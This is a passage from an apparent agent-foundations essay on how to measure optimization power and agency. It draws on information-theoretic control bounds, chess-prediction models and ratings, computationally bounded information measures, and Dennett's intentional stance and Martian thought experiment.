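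*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Jean-Charles Delvenne and Henrik Sandberg later generalised the bound from entropy to a wider class of costs. *Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation with Quantum Feedback* (2026) derives a quantum version, in which feedback cannot reduce a system's entropy by more than the mutual information it uses up.

Entropy doesn't depend on which result is the good one, though, and that matters for optimization. A controller that always left the wheel at 4 would produce just as predictable a result as one that always left it at 0. Similarly, someone who has to go out dressed for the weather could get a perfectly predictable result without a forecast by staying at home, even though that fails the goal. The bound therefore doesn't imply that a person who is always suitably dressed must have looked outside. In 2026 a research fellow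 in agent foundations addressed this by measuring how close the results come to a chosen goal distribution instead of how predictable they are. Coming closer than a policy without the observation again requires mutual information, apart from a correction term.

### How much can one observed bit unlock?

Touchette and Lloyd summarise their result by saying that each bit of information can reduce the entropy by at most one bit more than blind control could. The comparison is with *B*, the largest reduction that blind control can achieve from any starting distribution, not only the actual one. A controller that observes one bit can therefore end up more than one bit better off than it would have been without looking.

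A dial has eight positions, and a controller enters a guess at the current one. A correct guess resets the dial to 0, and a wrong one spins it to a random position other than 0. The dial is equally likely to start at 2 or 5. A controller that looks first always guesses correctly, so the dial always ends at 0. A controller that doesn't look can do no better than guess 2 or 5. It is wrong half the time, so the uncertainty about the final position is 1 + ½ log₂ 7, or about 2.4 bits, all of which the other controller removes with one bit of observation.

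The bound still holds. If the dial were known to start at 2, a blind controller could guess 2 and keep the entropy at zero, but no starting distribution lets it reduce the entropy. *B* is therefore 0, and the controller that looks removes 1 bit of entropy with 1 bit of information.

John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock, and conjectured that the answer was at most one. He measured optimization by the range of goals a system could bring about. The system receives a random goal, and the number of bits of optimization is how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. In his simplest example, the outcome is 0 if the action and a hidden bit are the same and 1 if they differ. The system has no influence over the outcome without seeing the hidden bit, but can produce either outcome if it sees it,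 so one observed bit unlocks one bit of optimization.

Wentworth then found a counterexample to his conjecture, with help from commenters. Suppose an action consists of a million-bit message and a guess at a 50-bit password. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and blank otherwise. A system that doesn't know the password guesses it about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so it controls about a billionth of a bit on average, while a system that knows the password controls a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds about a million bits of control. Wentworth thought that each observed bit might at most roughly double the amount of optimization, with some allowance for cases that start from zero, but he left the exact limit open.

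One reader felt that this was a cheat because it amounts to building a lock, and that we would have magic if the whole world worked this way. But locks are ordinary objects, and a little information about the right key gives its holder control over whatever is behind the door.

The one-for-one limit does hold for the measure used here, which is how improbable it was to do at least as well as the actual outcome. This follows from a variation on an argument that Wentworth sketched. Suppose an observation has 2ⁿ possible values. A blind system can guess the value at random and then do whatever the observing system would do if it saw that value. The guess is right with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the blind system reaches any given target at least 1/2ⁿ times as often as the observing system does. The observation therefore improves the chance of success by at most *n* bits. On the wheel, seeing the jolt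 raises the chance of finishing at 0 from 1/8 to 1, a gain of 3 bits. Knowing the password raises the chance of delivering one particular message from 1/2⁵⁰ to 1, a gain of 50 bits. Wentworth's million bits measure how many different messages the system could have delivered, not how improbable it was to deliver the one it did.

### The thermostat

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* thought Yudkowsky was making a mystery of something ordinary. One of them told him to learn control theory. If he sets a thermostat to 20 °C, the reader wrote, he can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely. He can't predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. At most he can say it will probably run more at night than by day. He can still be sure of the temperature, because the thermostat switches the heating on and off in response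 to it.

The reader is right that the pattern doesn't indicate intelligence, because the wheel's controller could be a few gears. But Yudkowsky had already written that "intelligence" was too narrow a word for these situations and that he preferred "optimization process". He gave natural selection as another example, since biologists can't predict the exact form of the next organism they observe.

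The thermostat also needs simple versions of what the passenger relied on in the driver: a set temperature, a strong enough heater and a working thermometer. On a night so cold that the heater runs continuously without reaching 20 °C, it has no further response available. The room's temperature then follows the weather and is just as hard to predict, as one would expect from Ashby's law.

The same reader disputed the contrast with astronomy, pointing out that astronomers don't normally step through the whole motion of the Solar System. They calculate an orbit from a formula and correct it for the pull of other bodies. This makes it less remarkable to predict an end without predicting the steps. But the astronomer's formula, like the shortcut for the coin, can also give the intermediate positions, while the passenger has no way to predict the turns.

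### The pinball

Another reader raised a harder case. A pinball's path is very hard to calculate, yet the ball reliably ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine. He asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?"

One reply was that water under gravity never flows uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later. A driver will head away from the airport to get round a closed road, whereas a ball stops when a ridge is in its way. This is a real difference, but it separates systems that plan from systems that don't. A thermostat doesn't make detours either, so this reply would group it with the pinball.

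Another reply was that someone who knows how likely the ball is to bounce each way at every pin can work out that it will reach the bottom, whereas predicting a chess player's win also requires knowing that the player is trying to win. The wheel shows that this is partly right. Knowing how often the controller takes each action isn't enough to predict the result, because the random controller takes each action just as often. But it is enough to know which action follows each jolt, and a person could learn that from the gears without thinking about a goal.

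Swapping the actions between occasions separates the two cases more clearly. If we record which way Monday's ball bounced at each pin and force Tuesday's ball to bounce the same way, it still reaches the bottom, because the table slopes and nearly every series of bounces ends there. If we record how far the controller turned the wheel on Monday and turn it the same amount after Tuesday's jolt, the wheel finishes at 0 only one time in eight. A driver's turns fail in the same way if they are repeated from another house.

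Touchette and Lloyd's bound puts this difference in general terms. The pinball table sends many starting states to one final state whatever happens along the way, so its predictability belongs under *B* and needs no information. Ashby's followers would call it buffering. The wheel's predictability belongs under *I*, and it disappears if the action no longer depends on the jolt. (Some readers also noted that somebody had to design a pinball machine that works. The slope may well be the result of optimization, but the ball isn't performing any.)

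This separation depends on what counts as the action. When a marble in a bowl is displaced, the side of the bowl pushes it back towards the middle, in a direction that depends on where the marble is. If that push counts as an action, it matches the disturbance as reliably as the controller's turn matches the jolt, and swapping pushes between occasions could throw the marble out of the bowl. If we instead treat the wheel and its controller as a single machine that returns to 0 after any jolt, it looks like a pinball table. So the division between *B* and *I* depends on where we put the boundary between the controller and what it controls.

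In many systems, the construction suggests where to draw the line between sensing and acting. If someone cuts the wire between a thermostat's thermometer and its heater, the heater still works but no longer responds to the temperature. A bowl has no such wire, because its shape both "detects" the marble's position and pushes the marble back. The distinction therefore holds well for thermostats, drivers and the wheel, and less well for systems whose sensing and acting can't be separated. Where it holds, it does so because of how the system is built, not because of how much anyone knows about it.

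### What an observer who saw the jolt can predict

Suppose the onlooker sees that the jolt was 5. They can now predict that the controller will turn the wheel back five clicks and that the wheel will finish at 0. Both uncertainties are zero, so the gap between an unpredictable action and a predictable result disappears, although the wheel and the controller haven't changed. Someone who saw the jolt but didn't know how the controller worked would have 3 bits of uncertainty about the action and 3 about the result. The gap appears only for observers who don't know the jolt but do know that the controller will cancel it.

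The fully informed predictor knows both the jolt and the action, so it finds the result no more predictable than the action. The entropy it assigns to the wheel is zero before and after the controller acts. The mutual information between jolt and action is also zero, because the predictor learns nothing new about the jolt from the action. Touchette and Lloyd write that a measurement reduces entropy only for those who know its outcome, while acting on the system can reduce it "for all observers". That applies to observers who share the initial uncertainty. Acting on the system can't reduce entropy for an observer who had no uncertainty to begin with, just as the driver's arrival counts for zero bits when measured by a predictor who was already certain of it.

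The rule that pairs each jolt with a turn of the same size doesn't depend on what an observer knows. Suppose a second controller always turns the wheel back five clicks. After a jolt of 5, both controllers return the wheel to 0. After a jolt of 2, the working controller would return it to 0, but the fixed one would leave it at 5. The fully informed predictor can work out from the gears what each controller would do after any of the eight jolts, even though it knows which jolt actually occurred. But anyone who defines optimization by a system's response to disturbance must first choose which disturbances to compare.

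## What if the observer has the facts but cannot compute their consequences?

The onlooker at the wheel didn't know the size of the jolt. In chess, both players know the rules and can see every piece, and nothing depends on dice, yet a weak player still can't foresee a champion's moves. The rules and the position determine which moves win, and in principle one could find them by following every line of play to its end and working backwards, but nobody can finish that calculation. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, therefore treats an actual game of chess as a game of partial knowledge, even though idealized chess is a game of perfect information.

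Some facts about a human champion are hidden from the observer, such as which openings the champion studied that morning. A deterministic chess program avoids this complication. Someone with the program's full code and the current position would know everything that determines its next move but, unlike Laplace's intelligence, could still be unable to work out that move by hand before the game ended.

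### Predicting a stronger player

Yudkowsky argues that anyone who could predict exactly where a stronger opponent would move could play at least as well as that opponent, by making the move they predict the opponent would make in their position. So when the builders of the chess program Deep Blue made it play better than they did, they gave up the ability to predict exactly where it would move.

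The argument assumes that the predictor can predict the champion's move in every position they might face, and soon enough to use the answer. Knowing a champion's favourite opening may be enough to predict ten moves, but not to play at a champion's level. The argument also doesn't work in reverse, since a player can be stronger than an opponent without being able to predict them. Yudkowsky thinks that exactly predicting a human player would take superhuman ability, because the predictor would also have to foresee the player's mistakes, which is more a matter of psychology than of chess.

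Even a weak chess player can predict some things about a strong player's game. Yudkowsky, who says he plays about two games a year, expects Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, to open with the king's pawn more often than with the king's knight's pawn. He also expects Kasparov to win, and not to allow a checkmate on the next move. He is less sure that Kasparov won't expose his queen to capture, because Kasparov might have a reason for the sacrifice that Yudkowsky has missed.

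An observer can easily be calibrated about such moves without knowing much. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, someone who gives each a probability of 1/37 is calibrated, because exactly one of them will happen. A better forecaster is also calibrated, but gives higher probabilities to the moves Kasparov actually makes.

Yudkowsky later called this situation "Vingean uncertainty", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, as we consider more intelligent programs, we become less confident of their exact actions and more confident of the final outcome.

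The entry adds that we needn't know the goal. If we found a well-made alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. The effect disappears in very simple, closed settings. An adult who knows the best play in noughts and crosses can't be surprised by a better move.

### The randomized Kasparov

Yudkowsky then imagines a chess opponent built from his own predictions. In each position, he gives a calibrated probability for every move Kasparov might make, and a computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. He therefore makes the same prediction about the computer's next move as about Kasparov's. Yet he would lose badly to Kasparov and could easily beat the computer.

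The computer even plays worse than Yudkowsky. All of its chess knowledge comes from his predictions. He would always play the best move he could find, but the computer plays that move only as often as he thinks Kasparov would.

Yudkowsky wrote that the computer would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov would never make. A reader objected that if Yudkowsky were certain Kasparov would never make a move, he would give it a probability of zero, and the computer would never make it either. This contradiction is only in the wording. Yudkowsky gives a small probability to a move that looks terrible mostly because it might be better than it looks, in which case Kasparov might well play it.

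Suppose he sees a queen sacrifice and thinks it is 5% likely to be sound. He expects Kasparov to play it 20% of the time if it is sound and 0.1% of the time if it isn't. His probability that Kasparov will play it is

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.01095

or about 1.1%. If Kasparov then plays it, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(sound | Kasparov plays it) = (0.05 × 0.20) / 0.01095 ≈ 0.91

The computer also plays the sacrifice with a probability of 0.01095, but it does so whether or not the sacrifice is sound:

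*P*(sound | the computer draws it) = (0.05 × 0.01095) / 0.01095 = 0.05

The two moves are equally surprising, at 6.5 bits each, because each had a probability of about 1.1%. But after Kasparov's move, Yudkowsky should think he has probably missed something, whereas after the computer's, he should think he has probably won a queen.

In 100,000 positions like this one, 5,000 of the sacrifices would be sound, and the two opponents would play them as follows:

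| Opponent | Sacrifices | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov | 1,095 | 1,000 | 95 |
| The computer | 1,095 | 55 | 1,040 |

If such a sacrifice were available on each of forty turns, the computer would play at least one unsound sacrifice in about a third of its games, and Kasparov would do so in about 4% of his.

Kasparov's choice is also evidence about the moves he rejects. If he plays something else, the probability that the sacrifice was sound drops from 5% to about 4%, whereas it stays at 5% if the computer plays something else. Arbital uses Deep Blue to explain the general reason. Deep Blue plays a move because it rates that move above all the others. If an onlooker thought the move unlikely, Deep Blue must have rated it above the move the onlooker thought best, so it is probably much better than it looked.

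An improbable action is therefore not, by itself, a sign of optimization. A player who moves at random is also hard to predict, and as one of Yudkowsky's readers observed, each surprise from such a player makes you more confident of winning. The formula for optimization power doesn't have this problem because it scores outcomes rather than actions.

Another reader instead attributed the computer's weakness to drawing one move at a time, since it might begin one plan and then make a move that belongs to another. This could hurt it, but as someone replied, most chess engines don't carry a strategy from one move to the next, and they can still compete with the best players. A player who finds a good move in every position doesn't need to remember why they made the last one.

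### Logical omniscience

Yudkowsky remarks that this situation is possible only because he isn't logically omniscient. A logically omniscient observer knows every consequence of what they know, with no limit on computation. Such an observer could calculate the probability of a complete game by multiplying the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

*P*(game) = *P*(*m*₁) × *P*(*m*₂ | *m*₁) × *P*(*m*₃ | *m*₁, *m*₂) × …

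The probability that Black will win is the sum of the probabilities of all the games that Black wins. Suppose two opponents have the same move probabilities in every position, and the observer would reply to both in the same way. Each complete game is then as likely against one opponent as against the other, so both opponents have the same chance of winning. An observer who had computed this sum could not expect to lose to one and beat the other.

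Yudkowsky can't do the sum because there are far too many possible games. He expects Kasparov to win because he knows Kasparov is a great player who is trying to win, and he can't derive that expectation from his predictions of individual moves. As Arbital puts it, his beliefs about the consequences of the moves are not fully contained in his probabilities for the moves.

If he could compute everything, he would know which sacrifices were sound, so he would replace his 1.1% with 20% for the sound ones and 0.1% for the unsound ones. A computer that drew its moves from these new predictions would sacrifice its queen as wisely as Kasparov does. The randomized player therefore improves as the predictor gets better at calculating. One reader imagined the extreme case, in which Kasparov has solved chess and predicts his own moves. A machine that drew its moves from those predictions would also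 have solved chess.

Yudkowsky learns no new facts about the board throughout this. He already knows the position and the rules, and they determine whether the sacrifice is sound. His 5% reflects his uncertainty about what follows from them.

### How predictable are chess results and chess moves?

Chess ratings allow us to put numbers on how predictable the results are. FIDE, the international chess federation, designed its ratings so that the difference between two players predicts how they will score against each other. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives a formula that closely approximates its official tables:

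*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Here *D* is the stronger player's rating advantage and *P* is that player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. An advantage of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, 400 points gives 0.91 and 800 points gives 0.99. Only rating differences matter, since FIDE (2023) describes the scale as arbitrary.

The official tables give slightly different figures. According to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, the weaker player's expected score is 0.08 at a 400-point gap, and a grandmaster rated 2650 has an expected score of exactly 100% against an opponent rated 1900. That rounding is harmless for calculating ratings, but it would make the tables a poor baseline for measuring optimization, because a win by the weaker player would count as infinitely many bits.

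Individual moves are much harder to predict, even for models trained to imitate people. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that its model predicted the move a human played 53% of the time, averaged over three skill levels. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for the successor model, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The test excluded the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorize, and positions where a player was short of time. If correct guesses were independent, a model with 57.1% accuracy would predict thirty moves in a row about once in 20 million attempts.

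The percentages for moves and results aren't directly comparable, because a position may offer dozens of moves but a game has only three results, so it is better to compare them in bits. Tang and colleagues report an average perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2, which is about the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely moves. That is about 2 bits per move, or 60 bits over thirty moves. If we ignore draws, a spectator who gives the stronger player a 99% chance of winning has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the result.

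This contrast depends on one player being stronger than the other. The rating formula gives two equally rated players an expected score of 0.5 each, so a spectator cannot confidently predict the winner, even if both are grandmasters.

Yudkowsky's remark about psychology also fits the data. Tang and colleagues used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, to predict human moves. Stockfish looks for the best move, and at the highest of three settings its choice matched the human's about 40% of the time, far less often than Maia-2's did. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 did substantially better when it could also see the previous seven positions, perhaps because people form plans that show in their earlier moves.

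For the strongest players, though, extra calculation does help a predictor. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, had Stockfish analyse the sixteen moves Maia-3 rated most likely in each position, then trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the analysis. In fast games by players with online ratings above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, it improved the model's fit by less than 1%. The benefit was greatest where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it. Carlson also compared versions trained on the same data with and without the engine's analysis, and concluded that the analysis caused the improvement.

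The result for the top group comes from only 105 players, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. It is still good evidence that a move's predictability depends on how much the predictor can compute, since Stockfish's analysis used only the position on the board. The result doesn't test whether a weaker player can predict a stronger one, because Stockfish is stronger than all of these players.

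### Information for an observer with limited computation

If uncertainty can come from limited computation, one could measure optimization relative to an observer with a stated limit on computation. The fully informed predictor would then be the special case with no limit. This definition would at least make the observer's abilities explicit.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a set *V* of prediction methods that the observer can use. The observer's uncertainty about *Y* after seeing *X* is the lowest average surprise that any of these methods achieves:

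*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*(*Y* | *X*)]

(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since there may be no best method.) The usable information that *X* provides about *Y* is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces this uncertainty:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Suppose *X* is a pair of fair coin tosses and *Y* is whether they match. An observer who can combine both tosses gets 1 bit of usable information about *Y*, because together they determine it. An observer who can use only one toss at a time gets none, since either toss alone leaves the chance of a match at one half. If someone compares the tosses and writes "match" or "differ" on a note, the limited observer gets the full bit by reading it.

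In Shannon's standard theory, the note adds no information, because it follows from the coins. Xu and colleagues make the same point with an encrypted message, which reveals as much as its plain text to an observer with unlimited computation. A human reader, however, learns much more once somebody has decrypted it. They also prove that giving an observer more methods never increases its uncertainty, and that allowing every possible method gives Shannon's measure.

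Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set the limit in computing steps. Among all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data *X* within a time limit *T*, they pick the program *P* that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits. They call this length the "epiplexity" of the data, short for epistemic complexity. It measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can find. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what the observer still can't predict.

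The difference from Shannon's entropy can be enormous. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell apart from coin tosses. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, the output has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy because the seed determines everything else. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an efficient observer without the seed, the time-bounded entropy is nearly the full length of the output, while the epiplexity hardly rises above a constant. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed against the beginning of the string and then predict the rest. (Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography assumes that they do.)

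Computation can also reveal structure. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning method are both short, so by the standard measures the trained network contains hardly any information beyond them. Finzi and colleagues think these measures leave out something important, since the network is large and plays better than any human. Similarly, a beginner who has just read the rules has nothing more to learn, in Shannon's sense, about which moves are good, but can't yet use the rules to find them.

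### What a budget fixes and what it leaves open

Neither theory is about optimization, because neither ranks outcomes as better or worse, but either could supply probabilities for the baseline. Limiting the observer's computation would not be enough by itself, because a spectator needs only the ratings and one line of arithmetic to give a player with an 800-point advantage a 99% chance of winning. Measured against that credence, the win scores only 0.014 bits, like the driver's arrival for the passenger.

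A budget makes more difference if the baseline also leaves the optimizer out. Suppose a chess program beats another program, and we ask what would have happened if a particular weaker program had played in the winner's place. All three programs are deterministic, and the observer has their code. The fully informed predictor can compute the game that the substitute would have played, so it gives the winner either 0 bits or infinitely many. An observer who can't compute that game might judge from the ratings that the substitute had a 1% chance of winning, which gives the winner 6.6 bits. This score is finite because the observer, despite having the same facts as the predictor, can't work out what follows from them.

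The score still depends on how much the observer can compute. An observer who can run the first half of the substitute's game might see that the substitute is a rook down and lower its estimated chance of winning to 0.1%, which raises the winner's score to 10 bits. For an observer who can run the whole game, the score is again 0 or infinity.

Stating a budget therefore fixes something definite. Two people who agree on the available facts, the time limit and the permitted methods must also agree on how good the best available prediction is, even if neither of them can find it. (Searching through all programs is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues use trained neural networks as an approximation.) But several choices remain:

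- **The size of the limit.** Nothing in the mathematics favours a second over an hour. One could give the observer the same computing time as the optimizer, but a wasteful optimizer would then face a better predictor than an efficient one that achieved the same result.
- **The computer.** The length of a program depends on the language it is in. Changing the language alters the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, whatever the data. That hardly matters for a million bits of data, but it could matter a great deal for a score of 6.6 bits.
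- **The kind of limit.** Finzi and colleagues mainly limit time, but say that one could limit memory or the type of model instead. Xu and colleagues leave the set of methods open.
- **What the observer starts with.** *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, considers a deterministic program that simulates financial crises. A model that sees only the simulated prices can learn a lot from them. If it also receives the simulator's code, there may be very little structure left to discover.
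- **The range of cases.** Both theories average over a probability distribution for the data, so somebody has to say which situations the observer might face and how likely they are.

A definition of agency could depend on the cost of computing resources instead of a fixed limit on computation. A commenter pointed to such a definition in a discussion of Abram Demski's idea of Vingean agency, which is the agency a system has for an observer who can predict it only through its goals. Under the commenter's definition, the same system can look like an agent to an observer with scarce computing resources but not to one with plenty.

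For example, suppose that predicting a chess program's moves from its goal takes almost no computation but leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about each move. Running a copy of the program removes the uncertainty but takes a billion steps per move. An observer willing to use fewer than half a billion steps to remove each bit of uncertainty will do better to predict from the goal, and an observer willing to use more will run the copy. If computation becomes plentiful enough, the first observer will also run the copy and will no longer need to think of the program as having a goal, even though the program is the same.

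## Does a system stop being an optimizer once it is understood?

Demski thinks one kind of agency does vanish for an observer who understands the system well enough. He imagines that Alice is smarter than Bob in every way. Bob believes she knows everything he knows and possibly more, so he expects her to do at least as well as his own best plan would. He can't work out what she will do, so he can narrow his expectations only by asking which outcomes would serve her goals. The passenger is in this position with the driver, and Yudkowsky is in it with Kasparov.

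Bob may then learn more about the world, or get better at calculating, until he overtakes Alice and can predict her actions directly. Alice then no longer has Vingean agency relative to him, although she herself has not changed.

Demski describes a spectrum from an Alice who knows everything Bob knows and more to an Alice so simple that Bob can predict her completely. In between, each knows some things the other doesn't. Demski puts Yudkowsky's optimization power near the first end. For him, ants are near the other end because he knows how they find the food in his house, though he still usually thinks "ants simply find the food" because that takes less effort. He suggests that all agency might be Vingean agency from some perspective.

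Oddly, this means Bob hardly needs to ascribe beliefs to Alice. If she wants cheese and turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left, without separately tracking what she thinks. A commenter objected with a case in which Alice has just invented general relativity and Bob is a mediocre physicist. Bob knows she believes that space and time are relative but has no idea what that means, so he should keep predicting with Newton's physics. Demski replied that Bob can accept the sentence as true without understanding it. He was less sure about a case where Alice fills a whiteboard with symbols that Bob can't even divide into equations, because Bob would have to predict her habits separately from his own beliefs.

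### What an omniscient theorist can still say

Decision theorists usually work from the predictable end of the spectrum. They prove representation theorems, which show that if someone's choices are consistent in certain ways, those choices maximise expected utility for some utilities and, in theorems such as Leonard Savage's, for some probabilities too. Demski points out that applying such a theorem requires knowing all the agent's choices, including hypothetical ones it will never face. Someone who knows all that can predict the agent without considering its goals, so the theorem's assumptions already exclude the Vingean aspect of agency.

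McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) make this omniscience explicit in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. Their theorist knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs, over any number of trials, and looks for a goal and a set of beliefs that would make those responses optimal. They prove that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a description can uniquely pick out a system if and only if the system is deterministic.

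The second result is less mysterious than it sounds. If a system's responses are fixed, one can credit it with the goal of responding in exactly that way, and nothing else would be optimal for that goal. If a system sometimes chooses at random and is still optimal, each action it might take must be as good as the others, so a system that always took one of them would do equally well. (Limits on memory can create exceptions.)

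An observer with complete knowledge of a system can therefore still describe it by a goal. But complete knowledge lets the observer describe everything this way, including stones, so such descriptions no longer help to tell a driver from a stone. There is also usually no single right description. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), notes that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

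### Yudkowsky's epistemic criteria

In the 2008 post that introduced optimization power, Yudkowsky also argued that it is worth talking about optimization when stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the description of later events by more than the length of that statement.

Suppose we want to report each of the driver's trips through ten three-way junctions to someone who has a map, and each trip starts from a different house. Listing the exit taken at each junction requires 15.8 bits per trip. If our reader knows that the driver always reaches the airport, we need only 4.8 bits to pick out one of the 27 successful routes. Knowing the goal therefore saves 11.1 bits per trip, which is also the driver's optimization power measured against random turns. If stating the goal and the driver's competence takes 20 bits, we use fewer bits overall from the second trip onward.

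Yudkowsky also requires that no better description let us avoid talking about optimization. Saying that a coin wants to land heads is pointless if we can say that it always lands heads. He calls this "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one", because a powerful enough mind might predict a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without referring to goals. In the example, a reader who can already work out every turn needs 0 bits per trip, and the 20 bits are wasted. Optimization is the better explanation, he writes, when we disturb a system and can no longer predict its intermediate steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

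These criteria determine when a description is useful to an observer, not whether it is true. An observer who can work out every turn gains nothing from knowing that the driver is heading to the airport, but the driver still scores 11.1 bits against random turns. Yudkowsky seems to accept this distinction, since he called the provably correct checkers program the most powerful optimizer possible for its game, even though one could predict its moves by running it.

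### The balloon

A reader asked Demski why it should be a problem that Vingean agency disappears. The density of gases and Archimedes' principle explain why a helium balloon rises. With enough computing power, one could instead add up the forces from all the molecules and get the same answer, very slightly more precisely. The reader wrote that every abstraction becomes dispensable once one can compute the level below it perfectly and with little effort, and that nobody considers this a flaw in the concept of density. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) similarly argues that concepts such as belief are meaningful only within approximate theories, and that it is unjustified to demand a test for them that works in every possible state of the world.

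Demski answered that he worries about a gap between theories. Expected utility theory is the best-developed framework for agency, but it makes no empirical predictions and doesn't connect agency to other notions of optimization that should be related to it. He suspects that leaving out uncertainty is one cause of the gap, and that it would cause a similar problem for someone trying to understand entropy.

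That grants most of the reader's point, but the balloon differs from Alice. Someone who adds up the molecular forces can still calculate the density by dividing the gas's mass by its volume, and will get the same figure as everyone else. Bob can't recover Alice's Vingean agency from a complete description of her, because that agency consists partly in his lacking such a description. If agency is to survive full understanding as density does, a fully informed observer must also be able to find it.

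### Dennett's Martians

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict a system. From the physical stance, one uses its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

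Dennett holds that anything really is a believer if the intentional stance reliably predicts a lot of its behaviour. The stance must also let us predict things we couldn't already predict. We could perfectly predict a lectern's behaviour by saying that it thinks it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would do nothing.

Robert Nozick, another philosopher, had raised an objection some years before. Suppose that beings far more intelligent than us, perhaps from Mars, come to Earth, and that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They are physicists of the kind Laplace imagined. They see the brokers and bids on Wall Street as clouds of particles, and can predict days ahead what ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. They never treat anyone as having beliefs or desires. If we are not believers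 from their point of view, then it seems that we are believers only from the point of view of an observer who shares our limitations.

Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something "perfectly objective". They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other motions, even those of other people, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see this misses a real pattern in the world. Dennett compares this to not knowing that many different devices can serve as the spark plug in an engine.

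He then sets up a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She greets the caller as "dear", asks whether he is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop on the drive and two human beings will get out, one of them holding a paper bag containing a bottle of alcoholic fluid.

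The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a huge number of interactions that the Earthling knows nothing about, such as the car slowing down at a crossing five miles away, without which it would have hit another vehicle. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how the Earthling could know that the human who got out to buy the bottle would get back in.

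Dennett admits a serious flaw in the story. The Martian is competing with the Earthling, so he already treats the Earthling as someone with beliefs and a wish to win, and it is hard to see how he could miss the same in other humans. Dennett suggests fixing this by having the Earthling learn the Martian language and enter the contest disguised as a Martian. He also concludes from the flaw that any being who observes, theorises and communicates must take the intentional stance towards itself.

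A member of an Oxford audience pointed out that the Martian could treat the Earthling as a physical system too. He would then have predicted the Earthling's prediction, so it wouldn't surprise him. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled by how that mechanism could produce a true sentence about the car when it was cut off from all the events the Martian had needed to know about.

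### Does the Martian miss a fact or only a shortcut?

The Earthling has a shortcut and can predict the car's arrival from one side of a telephone call, just as the airport passenger needed only a few facts about the driver. The Martian can predict it without the shortcut, and if the shortcut were all he lacked, Nozick's objection would stand, because whether an observer needs a shortcut depends on how much they can compute.

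The broker's telephone call involves more than a shortcut, because other finger movements would have had the same effect. This is a claim about what would have happened, so a Martian could correctly predict the whole future of Wall Street without ever considering it. But he already has the information he needs to test it. The laws that let him calculate the result of the actual call also let him calculate the result of any other, so he can change the finger movements in his model, run it again and see that the market does the same thing. He would get the same answer we do, so that answer is a fact about Wall Street and doesn't depend on any observer's limitations.

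So Dennett is right that someone can predict perfectly without knowing everything, but the Martian misses this fact only if he doesn't look for it. The same kind of fact is true of a marble in a bowl, which ends up at the bottom after many different shoves. The husband is more like the wheel's controller, because in different traffic he would have braked at other crossings and still arrived with the wine. The Martian can check that too, once he has chosen which changes in the traffic to try.

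### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact test. He says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data in full, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black and white bars with a few dots wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, about 70 bits are enough to say which. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 725 bits, which still leaves a saving. If half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing.

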